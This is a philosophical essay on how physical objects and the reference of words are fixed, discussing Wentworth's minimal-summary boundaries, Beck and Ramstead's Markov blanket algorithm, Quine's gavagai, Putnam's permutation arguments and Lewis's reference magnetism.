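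Wentworth therefore suggests that the flower is what lies inside a boundary where the summary is locally smallest, meaning that no small shift of the boundary would make the summary smaller. The restriction to small shifts matters because a boundary around the whole garden would leave nothing far away and need no summary.

This deals with the earlier counterexamples fairly well. Water molecules are interchangeable, so the layout of the veins stays the same when the flower exchanges its molecules. Another flower that looks the same has different veins. Water in a bucket destroys fine detail at least as thoroughly as air does. Expansion microscopy preserves the detail, which is why biologists use it. The program can also treat the rotting of the flower as a boundary in time, since what happens long afterwards hardly depends on the layout of the veins.

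### Determinism and microwaves

The argument relies on probabilities, which makes it hard to apply to the demon. If the simulation is deterministic and the program has the exact starting state, nothing about one o'clock is uncertain, so the flower at noon adds no information about it. Every boundary then has an empty summary, so none is better than any other.

Uncertainty could come from quantum noise, a range of possible starting states, or an observer who doesn't know all the details. Wentworth calls the observer the obvious answer but isn't fully satisfied with it, because he thinks a superintelligence with precise knowledge of every molecule should still be able to use the concept of a flower. His alternative is to look at causes. The summary would also have to contain whatever we need to predict far-away things after an intervention, such as someone cutting a vein. A vein cut at noon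 will still be cut at one o'clock, even in a deterministic world, so the boundary that stays in the first bed still needs the long summary.

But in a deterministic world, moving one cell also changes the path of some air molecule, which changes the paths of other molecules and eventually the bee's. Wentworth expects that chaos makes such effects look like noise, and admits that this is hand-wavy. They would look like noise to us, but it isn't clear that they would to the demon, which could calculate every one of them.

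A similar worry is that physicists could map the veins from three metres away using microwaves, which would mean that fine detail escapes all the time. Wentworth replies that "nearby" needn't mean close in space, so we can count the microwaves as nearby. Unless someone has set up an instrument to detect them, the information they carry disappears quickly when they hit other matter. The information matters only if it reaches other objects that we want to describe.

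If someone *has* set up an instrument, a computer disk stores the layout of the veins, and any boundary that leaves out the disk needs a summary 1,000 bits longer. The flower plus the disk would then have a smaller summary than the flower alone. The restriction to small shifts probably saves the proposal, since no small shift of a boundary around the flower would include a disk in another building. Wentworth considers a related case, a boundary that winds around every particle that interacts with the flower. He would exclude it by adding the complexity of the boundary to the size of the summary.

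We need some limit on what we count as nearby. If we could also count the flower at one o'clock as nearby, the boundary that stayed in the first bed would no longer need the long summary.

### Petals, missing cells and a cubic metre of air

A commenter asked how the program could determine that the user was pointing at the flower and not at a petal, since a petal is also an object. Wentworth expects a boundary that follows one petal to have a locally smallest summary of its own. The program can distinguish the two because the user drew the starting boundary around the whole flower. This boundary needn't be exact, because the program can move it to the nearest one with a locally smallest summary.

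This works less well for the flower minus one cell, another example from the comments. Wentworth accepts that it is a well-defined object, since anyone shown which cell to leave out could keep track of the rest, though people wouldn't normally think of it. But there is at least one such object for every cell, and there are far more if we can leave out several. No hand-drawn line is accurate enough to distinguish them, so the nearest boundary of the right kind may not be that of the whole flower. The cat's loose hairs raise the same problem. The penalty for complicated boundaries might help, because specifying one cell out of a hundred million takes about 27 extra bits. It would help less with a cell coming loose from the edge of a petal, where it isn't obvious which boundary is simpler.

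Wentworth thinks our words for objects can have sharp referents even when we lack the information to locate the objects' edges, or often switch from one referent to another. The commenter had suggested that we might count a doubtful cell as part of the flower if it later divides, but not if it soon dies. On Wentworth's view, the flower has a sharp boundary in that case, and we are waiting for the facts that determine where it is. That sounds like epistemicism about cats, except that we could eventually find the boundary. But the view assumes that we already had a rule about cells that divide.

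We can refer to the north half of the flower, but he says it isn't an object in its own right, because no locally smallest summary defines it. A cubic metre of air is similar. If someone points at one and asks where it is five minutes later, the answer could be the same region of space, the same molecules, or the region that the wind has carried along, and none of these is the natural answer.

The air is a convincing example. The half-flower is less convincing, because we could also track the particular cells that made up the north half at noon. This seems to be the same task as tracking the flower minus one cell, except that we leave out more cells. Wentworth doesn't say how many we can leave out before the remainder stops being an object. He imagines a culture with a word for the north half, perhaps because that half gets more sun and so carries information about something the culture cares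 about. He says the subjective part is the choice of which far-away things we are interested in.

Another commenter thought that people's concept of a flower is closer to a recurring pattern, despite the counterexample. Wentworth replied that lasting low-level structure causes many of the patterns we notice. They agreed that the proposal doesn't cover words such as "grammar", "running" and "cold". It also doesn't directly cover "water", since following one object through time is different from specifying which things belong to a kind.

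### Which ship the program would follow

Asked about the ship of Theseus, Wentworth accepts that several boundaries fit the user's starting line when someone rebuilds a ship from its old planks. The wood's structure carries over to the rebuilt ship, but the nails may be in different places and the pitch on the hull may be new. We can count whatever depends on those connections as nearby and ignore it, or count some of it as far away. He thinks these choices correspond to different notions of the ship, and that people hesitate in the same cases. He says the method would clearly count a ship rebuilt exactly, down to the last molecule, as the same ship.

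For the three-plank ship, suppose the grain of each old plank takes 1,000 bits to describe and the nail positions take 100 bits. Suppose also that the repairers copied the nail positions, but whoever rebuilt the old planks in the shed did not. A boundary that stays with the ship at the quay leaves all the old grain outside, so its summary needs 3,000 bits for the grain. A boundary that goes with the old planks leaves only the copied nail positions outside, which take 100 bits. A boundary that follows both branches leaves neither the grain nor the nail positions outside.

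On these invented numbers, the method ranks the planks above the repaired ship, and the four-dimensionalists' Y-shaped object above both. Most people in the rowboat surveys preferred the repaired boat. They could agree with the method only if nothing they cared about depended on the grain. We could then count the grain as nearby and drop it from the sum. This problem doesn't arise for molecules, because they have no grain.

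Suppose we specify the probabilities of the possible starting states and what counts as far away. The particles and laws then determine how large a summary each boundary needs, and so which boundaries have locally smallest summaries. The user's line selects one of these boundaries, or a small group of them. But a record of one garden doesn't include the probabilities, and what counts as far away depends on what someone wants to predict. Requiring a locally smallest summary still rules out most of the boundaries one could draw, including those that extend off through the air. Wentworth points out that people in different cultures mostly recognise the same objects.

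Wentworth had no working program. Simulating a garden at the molecular level would need too much computing power, so he suggested testing the idea on a wave, which moves and changes shape while its particles are replaced.

### Markov blankets

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, describe an algorithm that they have run on a kind of wave, though it looks for objects in a different way. It divides a system into an inside, a boundary and an environment. Write i, b and e for the variables in each. The boundary b is a Markov blanket for i if

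P(i, e | b) = P(i | b) P(e | b).

In other words, once we know b, we learn nothing more about i from e, or about e from i. For example, if heat can enter a house only through its walls, someone who knows the full history of the walls' temperature learns nothing more about the rooms by checking the weather.

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for networks in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows lead to) and the other parents of its children. In the Game of Life, a cell at one generation has nine parents, which are itself and its eight neighbours one generation earlier. It has nine children one generation later. The children's other parents are the 24 other cells in the surrounding five-by-five block, at the same generation as the cell. So every cell at every generation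 has a blanket of 42 cell-states, whether or not a glider is nearby. Beck and Ramstead make the same point about physical systems in general, and conclude that having a blanket isn't enough to make something an object.

Beck and Ramstead work within the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that describes any lasting thing by the statistics of its blanket. Much of the earlier work in this tradition required a blanket to consist of the same elements throughout. Beck and Ramstead argue that this requirement excludes some things that should count as objects and admits others that shouldn't. It excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, because the flame burns new material at every moment, but admits any arbitrary stretch of the fuse.

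In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski presents a similar difficulty, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. If each variable describes a small region of space at one time, a blanket is a fixed list of regions. But an animal's path depends on where it decides to go, so no fixed list can be its boundary. The replies persuaded Demski that this counts only against a narrow notion of a blanket, in which the arrows of a network determine the blanket. A blanket could also be a function of the variables that selects different regions depending on where the animal goes. Eisenstat's argument still shows that we have to know something about where the animal is before we can say which variables make up its blanket. For Wentworth's flower, the user's line provides some of that knowledge.

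### How the algorithm assigns its labels

Beck and Ramstead give each observed element a label (inside, boundary or environment) that can change over time. The elements might be balls, particles or points along a fuse. The model also has three small sets of latent variables, which summarise what the inside, the boundary and the environment are each doing as a whole. Each element's measurements depend only on the summary for its current label. The inside and the environment affect each other only through the boundary, and an element can't go from inside to environment without first becoming part of the boundary.

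The algorithm doesn't know the labels or the summaries, so it improves its estimates of both in turn.

1. It estimates how likely each label is for each element at each time, given the current summaries.
2. It estimates the three summaries over time, given those labels.
3. After repeating these steps, it adjusts the rules by which the summaries change and produce the measurements, and starts again.

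For each system, Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of training at least ten times. They kept the run with the highest score on a measure that rises with fit to the data and falls with model complexity.

They use that penalty to choose between the enormous number of possible blankets. They say the free energy principle can't make this choice itself, so they add a principle of parsimony, by which good labels are those that give a compact description of the whole system. This is very close to Dennett's test for real patterns, and they are similarly cautious about what follows. They do not claim that the labelled objects have any special metaphysical significance, only that the labels help with prediction, generalisation and compression.

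### A cradle, a fuse and a simulated cell

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls. When the ball at one end swings into the others, the ball at the far end swings out. Beck and Ramstead simulated it with up to three balls pulled back at the start. An older method with fixed blankets always picked out the middle ball as the object, however the balls moved. The new method most often settled on one of two labellings.

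| | Labelling found most often | Next most common labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Balls swinging on one side | object | object |
| Balls swinging on the other side | object | environment |
| Balls hanging nearly still | environment | boundary |
| Balls moving fast for an instant in a collision | boundary | not treated separately |

The more common labelling has one object that jumps from one end of the row to the other, much as a glider moves although no cell does. Most of the time, no ball is part of this object's boundary. In the other labelling, two objects on opposite sides push each other through the balls between them. Beck and Ramstead say that people also see the cradle in these two ways, as a single pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. The positions and speeds of the balls are the same in both labellings. Beck and Ramstead's scoring rule can rank the two, but a higher score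 would only mean that one gives a better compressed description. Someone who wants to know what happened to a particular ball may prefer the lower-scoring one.

The burning fuse is the example most like Wentworth's wave. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, giving it the temperature and the amounts of fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along each fuse. It labelled the flame as the object, the front and back edges of the burning zone as its boundary, and both the burnt and the unburnt fuse as the environment. In one run the flame went out partway along, and the object label disappeared with it. Some training runs gave less sensible results, such as counting the burnt part as the object, but these had lower scores.

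This is good evidence that a program can track something whose material is constantly changing, without being given its starting location. The latent variables were odder than the labels, because the one for the inside of the flame reflected how much heat the flame released, while the one for the environment better indicated the flame's location.

The Lorenz attractor is a set of three equations whose solution circles one of two centres for a while and then unpredictably switches to the other. There is only one moving point, so the labels divide up its history rather than the parts of a system. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as one object that changes its identity as it passes through a transition. That is a reasonable description, but it shows that an "object" label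 from this algorithm needn't correspond to a thing.

For their last experiment, Beck and Ramstead used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract and repel one another according to distance. The particles start out disordered, then form something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows whip-like arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the disordered state, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

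A biologist would probably say that the cell had one membrane, which changed. The algorithm gave the membrane a new label when the arms appeared, because it had begun to behave differently. This is a serious problem for tracking a flower, since a program that relabels a membrane when it grows arms might also relabel a bud when it opens. Beck and Ramstead define a type of object by how its boundary behaves, so their labels partly indicate what kind of thing is present, but Wentworth wanted to know whether it is still the same object.

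The algorithm also assumes that the summaries change linearly, and Beck and Ramstead say this version can't be relied on for prediction. Without new data, its labels quickly drift towards randomness.

### Whether a blanket is a real boundary

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object to much of the earlier work on the free energy principle. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a statistical model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be physical boundaries of things such as cells and animals. The mathematics supports only Pearl blankets. They think it is a mistake to treat a blanket in a model as a boundary in the world.

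Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a simulation by Friston in which particles in a fluid clump together. Friston built a network of which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and traced their parents, children and children's other parents. These made up the blanket, a shell round the eight that looks rather like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues say that this is unsurprising when the forces are short-range. They add that the network included electrochemical influences but not the Newtonian forces in the same simulation, and that someone had to decide how many particles to count as inside. In general, we have to choose what is inside before we can find its blanket.

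Even with that choice made, the blanket can be in the wrong place. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, nerve cells in the spine make the leg kick. The patient can also kick on purpose, by sending a command from the brain to the same nerve cells. So in a simple network, the hammer and the command are both parents of the activity in the spine. The command's blanket includes any other parents of its children, so it includes the hammer, even though nobody thinks the hammer is part of the patient's boundary.

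A more detailed network could put tendons and sensory nerves between the hammer and the spine, and the hammer would then no longer be part of the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues take this to show that blankets depend on how finely we model a system, and that choosing the best model won't remove this dependence, because the choice depends on the data we have collected.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that moving from a useful model to a claim about what exists is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two where Bruineberg and colleagues draw a sharp line. Their view seems right for the fuse, because the algorithm found the flame from three quantities that matter physically, and another good model of the same fuse would probably put the flame in much the same place. It seems less right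 for the cradle, where the same model produced two different results.

Beck and Ramstead agree with the critics that most systems have a vast number of blankets, which is why they added parsimony. With their algorithm, people no longer have to choose the inside by hand. But a person still chose to measure fuel and temperature, and to allow for 11 objects in the simulated cell.

### Dividing spots and a simulated cup

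*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tests whether a plausible physical boundary is a Markov blanket. In the Gray–Scott system, two chemicals react and spread out, and they can form spots that grow and divide somewhat like cells. The study uses the flux of chemicals to define each spot's blanket. If this definition is right, the inside and outside of a spot should be statistically independent once we account for the flux.

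The dependence didn't vanish. In one version of the test, taking the flux into account raised it from 0.086 to 0.148 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This can happen when two things have a common effect and we learn about that effect. For example, if we know that the patient kicked and that nobody used a hammer, we can infer that she meant to. Something similar may be happening in the spots, though the test doesn't establish that.

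*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* repeats the test with a different way of finding spots, to check whether the result came from how the study separated neighbouring ones. The linear correlation was still −0.259 when the analysis left out spots that touched, but only −0.068 when it separated those spots and included them. For the added cases alone, taking the flux into account removed most of a small dependence. So the size of the failure depends partly on how one draws the spots, but the main result held under both methods. That result counts against one natural choice of blanket in one system, but it doesn't test the labels that Beck and Ramstead's algorithm would assign, or whether a boundary round a spot needs a small summary in Wentworth's sense.

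In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) adds a designer's requirements to Beck and Ramstead's algorithm. He simulates a cup as 30 points, each with measurements such as temperature, heat flow and wall thickness, and the program looks for a boundary that fits the data and meets the requirements. In one simulation, the cup was double-walled and its outside was at about 31 °C. From the same data, the program found a boundary of 3 points with the requirements for an espresso cup and 21 points with those for a travel mug. In another simulation, he changed only the desired outside temperature, raising it in steps from 25 °C to 80 °C. The boundary had 2 points at every step up to about 76 °C and 11 points at 80 °C.

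Possati concludes that requirements can help determine what type of object something is when the physical data leave it unclear. He presents the simulations as an illustration of the theory, not as evidence about real cups. They are a weak illustration because the program tends to add points that bring the boundary's average closer to the designer's targets, so different targets were likely to produce different boundaries. A boundary of 3 points out of 30 is also hard to recognise as a cup's surface.

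## Rabbits, cats and cherries: arguments that all the facts leave reference open

The user in Wentworth's garden drew a line round the flower, which told the program what to follow. Someone learning a word usually gets no such line. She hears people use the word and has to work out from the situation what they mean. W. V. Quine argued that even complete information of this kind would leave the word with many possible referents. Hilary Putnam argued, more drastically, that "cat" might as well refer to cherries. If they are right, the demon could find the boundary of every object and still be unable to say what any word stands for.

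### Gavagai

Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how she then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations. She also has to guess which words mean yes and no. The speaker says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl. Eventually she finds that he agrees to "Gavagai" whenever she would agree to "Rabbit". For Quine, the two sentences then have the same stimulus meaning, because the same patterns of stimulation prompt people to accept or reject them.

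From this she can work out how to translate the one-word sentence, but not what "gavagai" refers to as a term. It could refer to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and pointing at one is pointing at them all.

She could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If he says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But she has assumed that his expression for "is the same as" means identity. If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", he could give the same answer while talking about rabbit parts. He might also deny that a brown rabbit with one white foot is a "white gavagai", which again suggests that the word means the whole animal. But his word for "white" could mean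 "part of a white animal". Philosophers disagree about whether such adjustments are always possible. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to find tests that would rule them out, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard think that some alternative translation will always survive, however odd it looks.

Rabbit stages are a reasonable candidate for the referent of "rabbit". Sider and Hawley hold that "the ship" refers to a momentary stage, and they would presumably say the same about "the rabbit".

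Quine also gave a real example, from Japanese. The phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a word used in counting animals, and a word for oxen. One can take the counting word as part of the numeral, so that the last word refers to individual oxen. Or one can take the last word to refer to cattle in bulk, as "water" refers to water, so that the phrase means "five head of cattle". Both analyses translate the whole phrase correctly.

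Quine accepted that a working linguist will choose "rabbit" but, according to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), held that she has no objective basis for this choice. She follows a practical maxim, roughly that a short word probably refers to something that lasts and moves as a whole against its background.

### When the physics is settled

Quine came to think that readers had paid too much attention to this example. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) says the example shows at best that the reference of terms is inscrutable, since the *sentence* "Gavagai" has a good translation. His stronger claim, the indeterminacy of translation, concerns whole sentences. Two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to do, yet give conflicting English translations of the same sentence.

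His argument starts from the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. Many philosophers accept that two physical theories could conflict and still predict the same observations in every possible case. For example, space might be curved on theory A, while on theory B it is flat and a force bends light rays and measuring rods to exactly the same effect. Suppose a translator meets a physicist who speaks an unknown language. She can match his observation sentences with her own, but she can't tell from this whether he believes A or B, because both predict the same observations. Asking him won't help, because she can translate his answers to fit either theory.

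Noam Chomsky objected that this is just underdetermination again. Linguists have limited evidence, but so do physicists, and nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about what tables are made of. Quine replied that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to underdetermination. To see the difference, suppose the demon tells us that A is the true theory. We then learn a fact about space that we lacked. But according to Quine, we still don't know whether the foreign physicist believes A or B, and translation would remain open even if the demon told us "the whole truth about nature".

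Whether this follows depends on which physical facts bear on meaning. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine argues that a linguist has to be a behaviourist, because we learn language by observing what other people say and do and having them correct us. But the demon also knows the state of every neuron in the physicist's head. Quine denies that brain physiology would help. He says we can expect a physical difference behind every genuine difference between mental states, but not behind every distinction we can draw in ordinary talk of beliefs.

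That is surely true of some distinctions, but he doesn't show that the difference between believing A and believing B is one of them. The physicist's brain might go through the steps of a calculation with curved space and never through the steps for the bending force. And the way we learn a language limits only the evidence learners have, which doesn't show that there is nothing more to meaning than that evidence. Robert Kirk similarly objects that to get from underdetermination to indeterminacy, Quine has to assume there are no facts about translation beyond the matching of observation sentences, and anyone who grants this has already accepted indeterminacy.

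Quine also said that the claim comes in degrees. Someone who thinks observation leaves only the most speculative physics open needs to accept indeterminacy only there. Quine himself thought indeterminacy extended to talk of ordinary bodies. He admitted that he had no real case of rival translation manuals, since hardly anyone will translate an unknown language from scratch twice.

### Three objects, reshuffled

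The rival referents of "gavagai" are all in the same place, but a permutation of objects can produce rivals that are unrelated to each other. Suppose a world contains only Tibbles the cat, Hazel the rabbit, and a mat, with Tibbles on the mat and Hazel sitting beside it. A function π sends Tibbles to Hazel, Hazel to the mat, and the mat to Tibbles. We then reinterpret the language so that each name refers to whatever π assigns to its original referent, and each predicate applies to whatever π assigns to the things it originally applied to.

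| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | Hazel |
| "Hazel" | Hazel | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | Tibbles |
| "is a cat" | Tibbles | Hazel |
| "is an animal" | Tibbles, Hazel | Hazel, the mat |
| "is on" | Tibbles and the mat, in that order | Hazel and Tibbles, in that order |

On the permuted interpretation, "Tibbles is on the mat" is about Hazel and Tibbles. It is still true, because the permuted "is on" applies to Hazel and Tibbles in that order. "Hazel is a cat" is still false, because "Hazel" now refers to the mat and "is a cat" applies only to Hazel.

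Every other sentence keeps its truth value too. Suppose a name refers to a, and a predicate applies to the objects in a set E. After the permutation, the name refers to π(a) and the predicate applies to the objects in π(E), the set of objects that π assigns to the members of E.

- A simple sentence, such as "Hazel is an animal", is true on the permuted interpretation if and only if π(a) is in π(E). Since π never sends two objects to the same object, this holds if and only if a is in E, which is what made the sentence true originally. The same reasoning covers pairs.
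- The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, and these haven't changed.
- For "something" and "everything", an object x meets a condition on the ordinary interpretation if and only if π(x) meets it on the permuted one. As x runs through all three objects, so does π(x). So something meets the condition on one interpretation if and only if something does on the other, and likewise for everything.

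Three objects have six permutations. One leaves every object in place, and the other five give deviant interpretations. A hundred objects have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ permutations. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, gives the general proof, with an example in which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy.

Quine used the same method and accepted the result. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he says the name "Tabitha" can refer to the entire universe minus the cat Tabitha, so long as we reinterpret every predicate to match. He thought objects serve only as nodes in the structure of a theory, and that the evidence is the same whatever the nodes are. For his own language, he held that if we take our words at face value, "rabbit" refers to rabbits, whatever they are. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains that when he said someone else's word refers to rabbits, he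 meant only that translating it as his own word "rabbit" is part of a workable translation scheme. This position is stable, but it gives up the idea that a relation between the word and the animals makes the translation correct.

### Cats and cherries

So far, we have said only which objects each word in the permuted interpretation actually applies to, not which it would apply to if Tibbles got off the mat. If the permuted "is on" still applied to Hazel and Tibbles in that case, "Tibbles is on the mat" would stay true when it should be false. The truth values of sentences in other possible situations might therefore seem to rule out the deviant interpretations.

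Putnam (1981), in *Reason, Truth and History*, argued that the facts don't determine what words refer to. He defined two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose extensions change from one situation to another.

| Situation | Cats\* are | Mats\* are | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true | true |
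| Some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false | false, since no cherry is on a quark |

The two sentences have the same truth value in every possible situation. In the actual world, which has cats on mats and cherries on trees, the second sentence is about cherries. So even if we knew exactly when "a cat is on a mat" is true, we couldn't infer that "cat" refers to cats. Putnam proved that a whole language can be reinterpreted in the same way.

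### A theory that can't be false

These arguments start from an interpretation on which our sentences are true and construct others. Putnam's model-theoretic argument doesn't even need the true interpretation. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of referents to its names and extensions to its predicates, that makes every sentence of the theory true. Two results from logic are enough. Every consistent theory has a model, and a theory with an infinite model also has models of every larger infinite size, and of smaller infinite sizes as well. (Both results concern first-order logic, which has "not", "and", "every" and "some", and generalises only about objects, and a language with no more than countably many words.)

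Let T be any consistent theory that has infinite models, and suppose that the world contains infinitely many things.

1. T has a model M with exactly as many objects as the world.
2. We can therefore pair off the objects in M with the things in the world, one to one.
3. Let each name refer to the partner of whatever it refers to in M, and let each predicate apply to the partners of whatever it applies to in M.
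4. By the reasoning we used for the permutation, every sentence of T is now true of the world.

We can give a small example without using the theorems. Someone in the three-object world believes that exactly one thing is a ghost and that it is on the mat. If we let "ghost" apply to Tibbles and interpret the other words as before, both beliefs are true.

Putnam aimed the argument at realists who think that a theory could pass every test we might ever apply and still be false. If the only constraint on what our words refer to is that our theory must come out true, a consistent theory can hardly be false. Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) calls this conclusion incredible but accepts the mathematics as sound and rather trivial, since it requires only that the theory be consistent and the world contain enough things. Timothy Bays has questioned Putnam's use of model theory, and Button's *The Metamathematics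 of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* defends Putnam on most points.

Lewis therefore looked for the mistake in the assumption about reference. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This works because his other words, such as "murder" and "London", already refer to things. The model-theoretic argument assumes that our whole vocabulary gets its referents this way at once, as whatever would make our total theory true. On this view, which Lewis called global descriptivism, no words already have referents, so nothing limits what the descriptions can pick out. He concluded that something besides the truth of our theory must constrain reference.

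### Just more theory

Causation is the obvious candidate. According to the causal theories discussed earlier in connection with water, "Tibbles" refers to Tibbles because people's uses of the name trace back to that cat and not to Hazel. Putnam replied that a theory of causation is just more theory. If we add the sentence "Tibbles causes people to use the name 'Tibbles'" to everything else we believe, the permuted interpretation makes that sentence true as well, because it reassigns "causes" along with all the other words.

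Lewis, following Michael Devitt, answered that Putnam had misunderstood the constraint. An interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not just make our sentences about it true. Hazel didn't cause people to use the name "Tibbles", whatever we let the word "causes" apply to, so the permuted interpretation is wrong.

A sceptic can ask how the word "causes" in this answer got its referent. If the answer mentions causation again, he can ask again. Lewis admits that a defender can't win under these rules, but says that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". He seems to be right, because if causal links connect words with things, they did so before anyone had a theory of reference, much as apples fell before anyone had a word for gravity. Lewis thinks Putnam's reply is tempting because we assume that we decide how reference works. If we did, the decision would have to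 be something we say or think, and it really would be one more sentence to interpret.

But the answer shows only that a constraint of this kind could exist, not that causation is the right one. Lewis argued that since Putnam's conclusion is false, there must be *some* constraint, whether or not we can find out what it is. The demon could work out from the particles what caused each use of "Tibbles", but it would need to use its concept of reference to know that these causes matter.

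### What causation can't separate

Causal links rule out Hazel as the referent of "Tibbles" and cherries as the referents of "cat", but they do much less to separate rabbits from rabbit stages. Light bounces off some fur and reaches the speaker's eyes, and he says "Gavagai". The rabbit is a cause of his saying it, but so are its present stage and the patch of fur, which is an undetached rabbit part. Williams notes that permutation arguments don't work against a causal theory of reference, but that Quine's argument about rabbits arguably does. If anything, a strict causal test favours the wrong candidates, because the rabbit's far side and early life had less to do with the light than the fur did.

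Even the universe minus the rabbit contains the sun and the speaker's own eyes, which are among the causes of every utterance of "Gavagai". A causal theorist must therefore specify which kind of cause determines reference, and this is hard to do without already favoring whole animals as referents.

She could look at many uses together. If the speaker follows one rabbit all day and keeps saying that it is the same gavagai, he seems to be talking about something that lasts. But this raises the question again of whether his word for "same" expresses identity or the relation between stages of one rabbit. No object causes people to say "same" in the way that rabbits cause them to say "rabbit", so a causal theory that works for names and simple predicates doesn't apply to this word. She could say that the brain's machinery for tracking objects settles the question, since it follows bodies through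 time. This is promising, but someone who believes in stages will say that the machinery links one stage to the next.

### Natural referents

Lewis thought causation matters to reference mainly because our own descriptions mention it, as when we take beech trees to be whatever causes our use of "beech tree". On his view those descriptions are part of our theory, so he looked for a constraint outside the theory instead of relying on causation. He took one from G. H. Merrill, who had suggested that the referents themselves supply the constraint. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, but a few mark real similarities in nature, and other things being equal, a word refers to one of those few. Philosophers now call this view reference magnetism.

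Lewis made naturalness a matter of degree. The perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones, and his examples were mass, charge and the properties of quarks. According to Sider's *Accept no substitutes* (2025), the core idea is that the distribution of these properties constitutes the fundamental facts. Any other property is more natural the shorter its shortest definition in terms of them (Williams, *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*). Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural class than green things. "Grue" things, which are green until some date and blue afterwards, form a less natural class still. For Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of what we say.

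This measure deals with the cherry example, because the definition of "cat\*" mentions mats, cherries and trees as well as cats, and so should be much longer than the definition of "cat". But someone who took "cat\*", "mat\*" and a few similar terms as basic could reverse the comparison by defining "cat" with a complicated clause about cats\* and mats\*. The measure therefore needs one privileged vocabulary, which Lewis thought physics provides.

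Williams argues that Lewis's preference for natural referents can be motivated by his account of laws of nature, and isn't just a rule he invented to escape Putnam's argument. Lewis had met a similar problem about laws. Take the true theory of particles and add a law about what an atom would do if it travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the longer theory fits the facts equally well. Lewis said the extra law isn't a law because the theory without it is simpler. But simplicity has to be measured in a fixed vocabulary. Otherwise someone could invent a predicate P that applies to things just when the longer theory is true, and state the whole theory as "something is P". So Lewis required a theory's basic terms to stand for fundamental properties. If a theory of what our words refer to must be simple in the same sense, a preference for natural referents follows.

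Lewis conceded in a footnote, however, that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He had also said that naturalness doesn't single out one of the candidates for Tibbles, which differ in their loose hairs. He was content with this because he thought a sensible realist should accept moderate indeterminacy. So reference magnetism, at least as Lewis presented it, was meant to rule out interpretations on which "cat" refers to cherries, and he didn't expect it to settle Quine's rabbit example. His preference for natural candidates resembles the maxim Quine gave his linguist, but Quine treated the maxim as a convenience in translation, whereas Lewis thought the preference was part of what makes an interpretation correct.

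### The length of "flower"

A definition of "flower" in terms of quarks and electrons would be immensely long. It would have to cover orchids, daisies and the flowers of grasses, whether in bud or wilting, and exclude leaves and plastic roses. It might have no end, for the same reason that a bridge principle for pain might be an open-ended list. Lewis expected long definitions for "the moderately elite classes of cats and pencils and puddles", but thought that the definitions of really bad candidates would be far longer. That is true of candidates built out of cats and cherries, but it is much less obvious for candidates built directly out of particles.

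A physicist could define in a few pages the class of connected lumps of matter that weigh less than a kilogram and are between 80 and 95 per cent water. This class includes many flowers, but also slugs, mushrooms and cucumbers. If "flower" referred to it, many of our beliefs would be false, such as the belief that slugs aren't flowers. But Lewis's balance allows some loss of truth in exchange for naturalness, and the definition of this class might be billions of symbols shorter than a definition of flowers. If length counts for much, "flower" refers to small wet lumps. We could make length count for so little that a few false sentences outweigh any difference in it, but then naturalness would do hardly anything except break exact ties. John Hawthorne, who commented on Williams's paper, also doubted whether definitions in microphysical terms give the right measure of naturalness.

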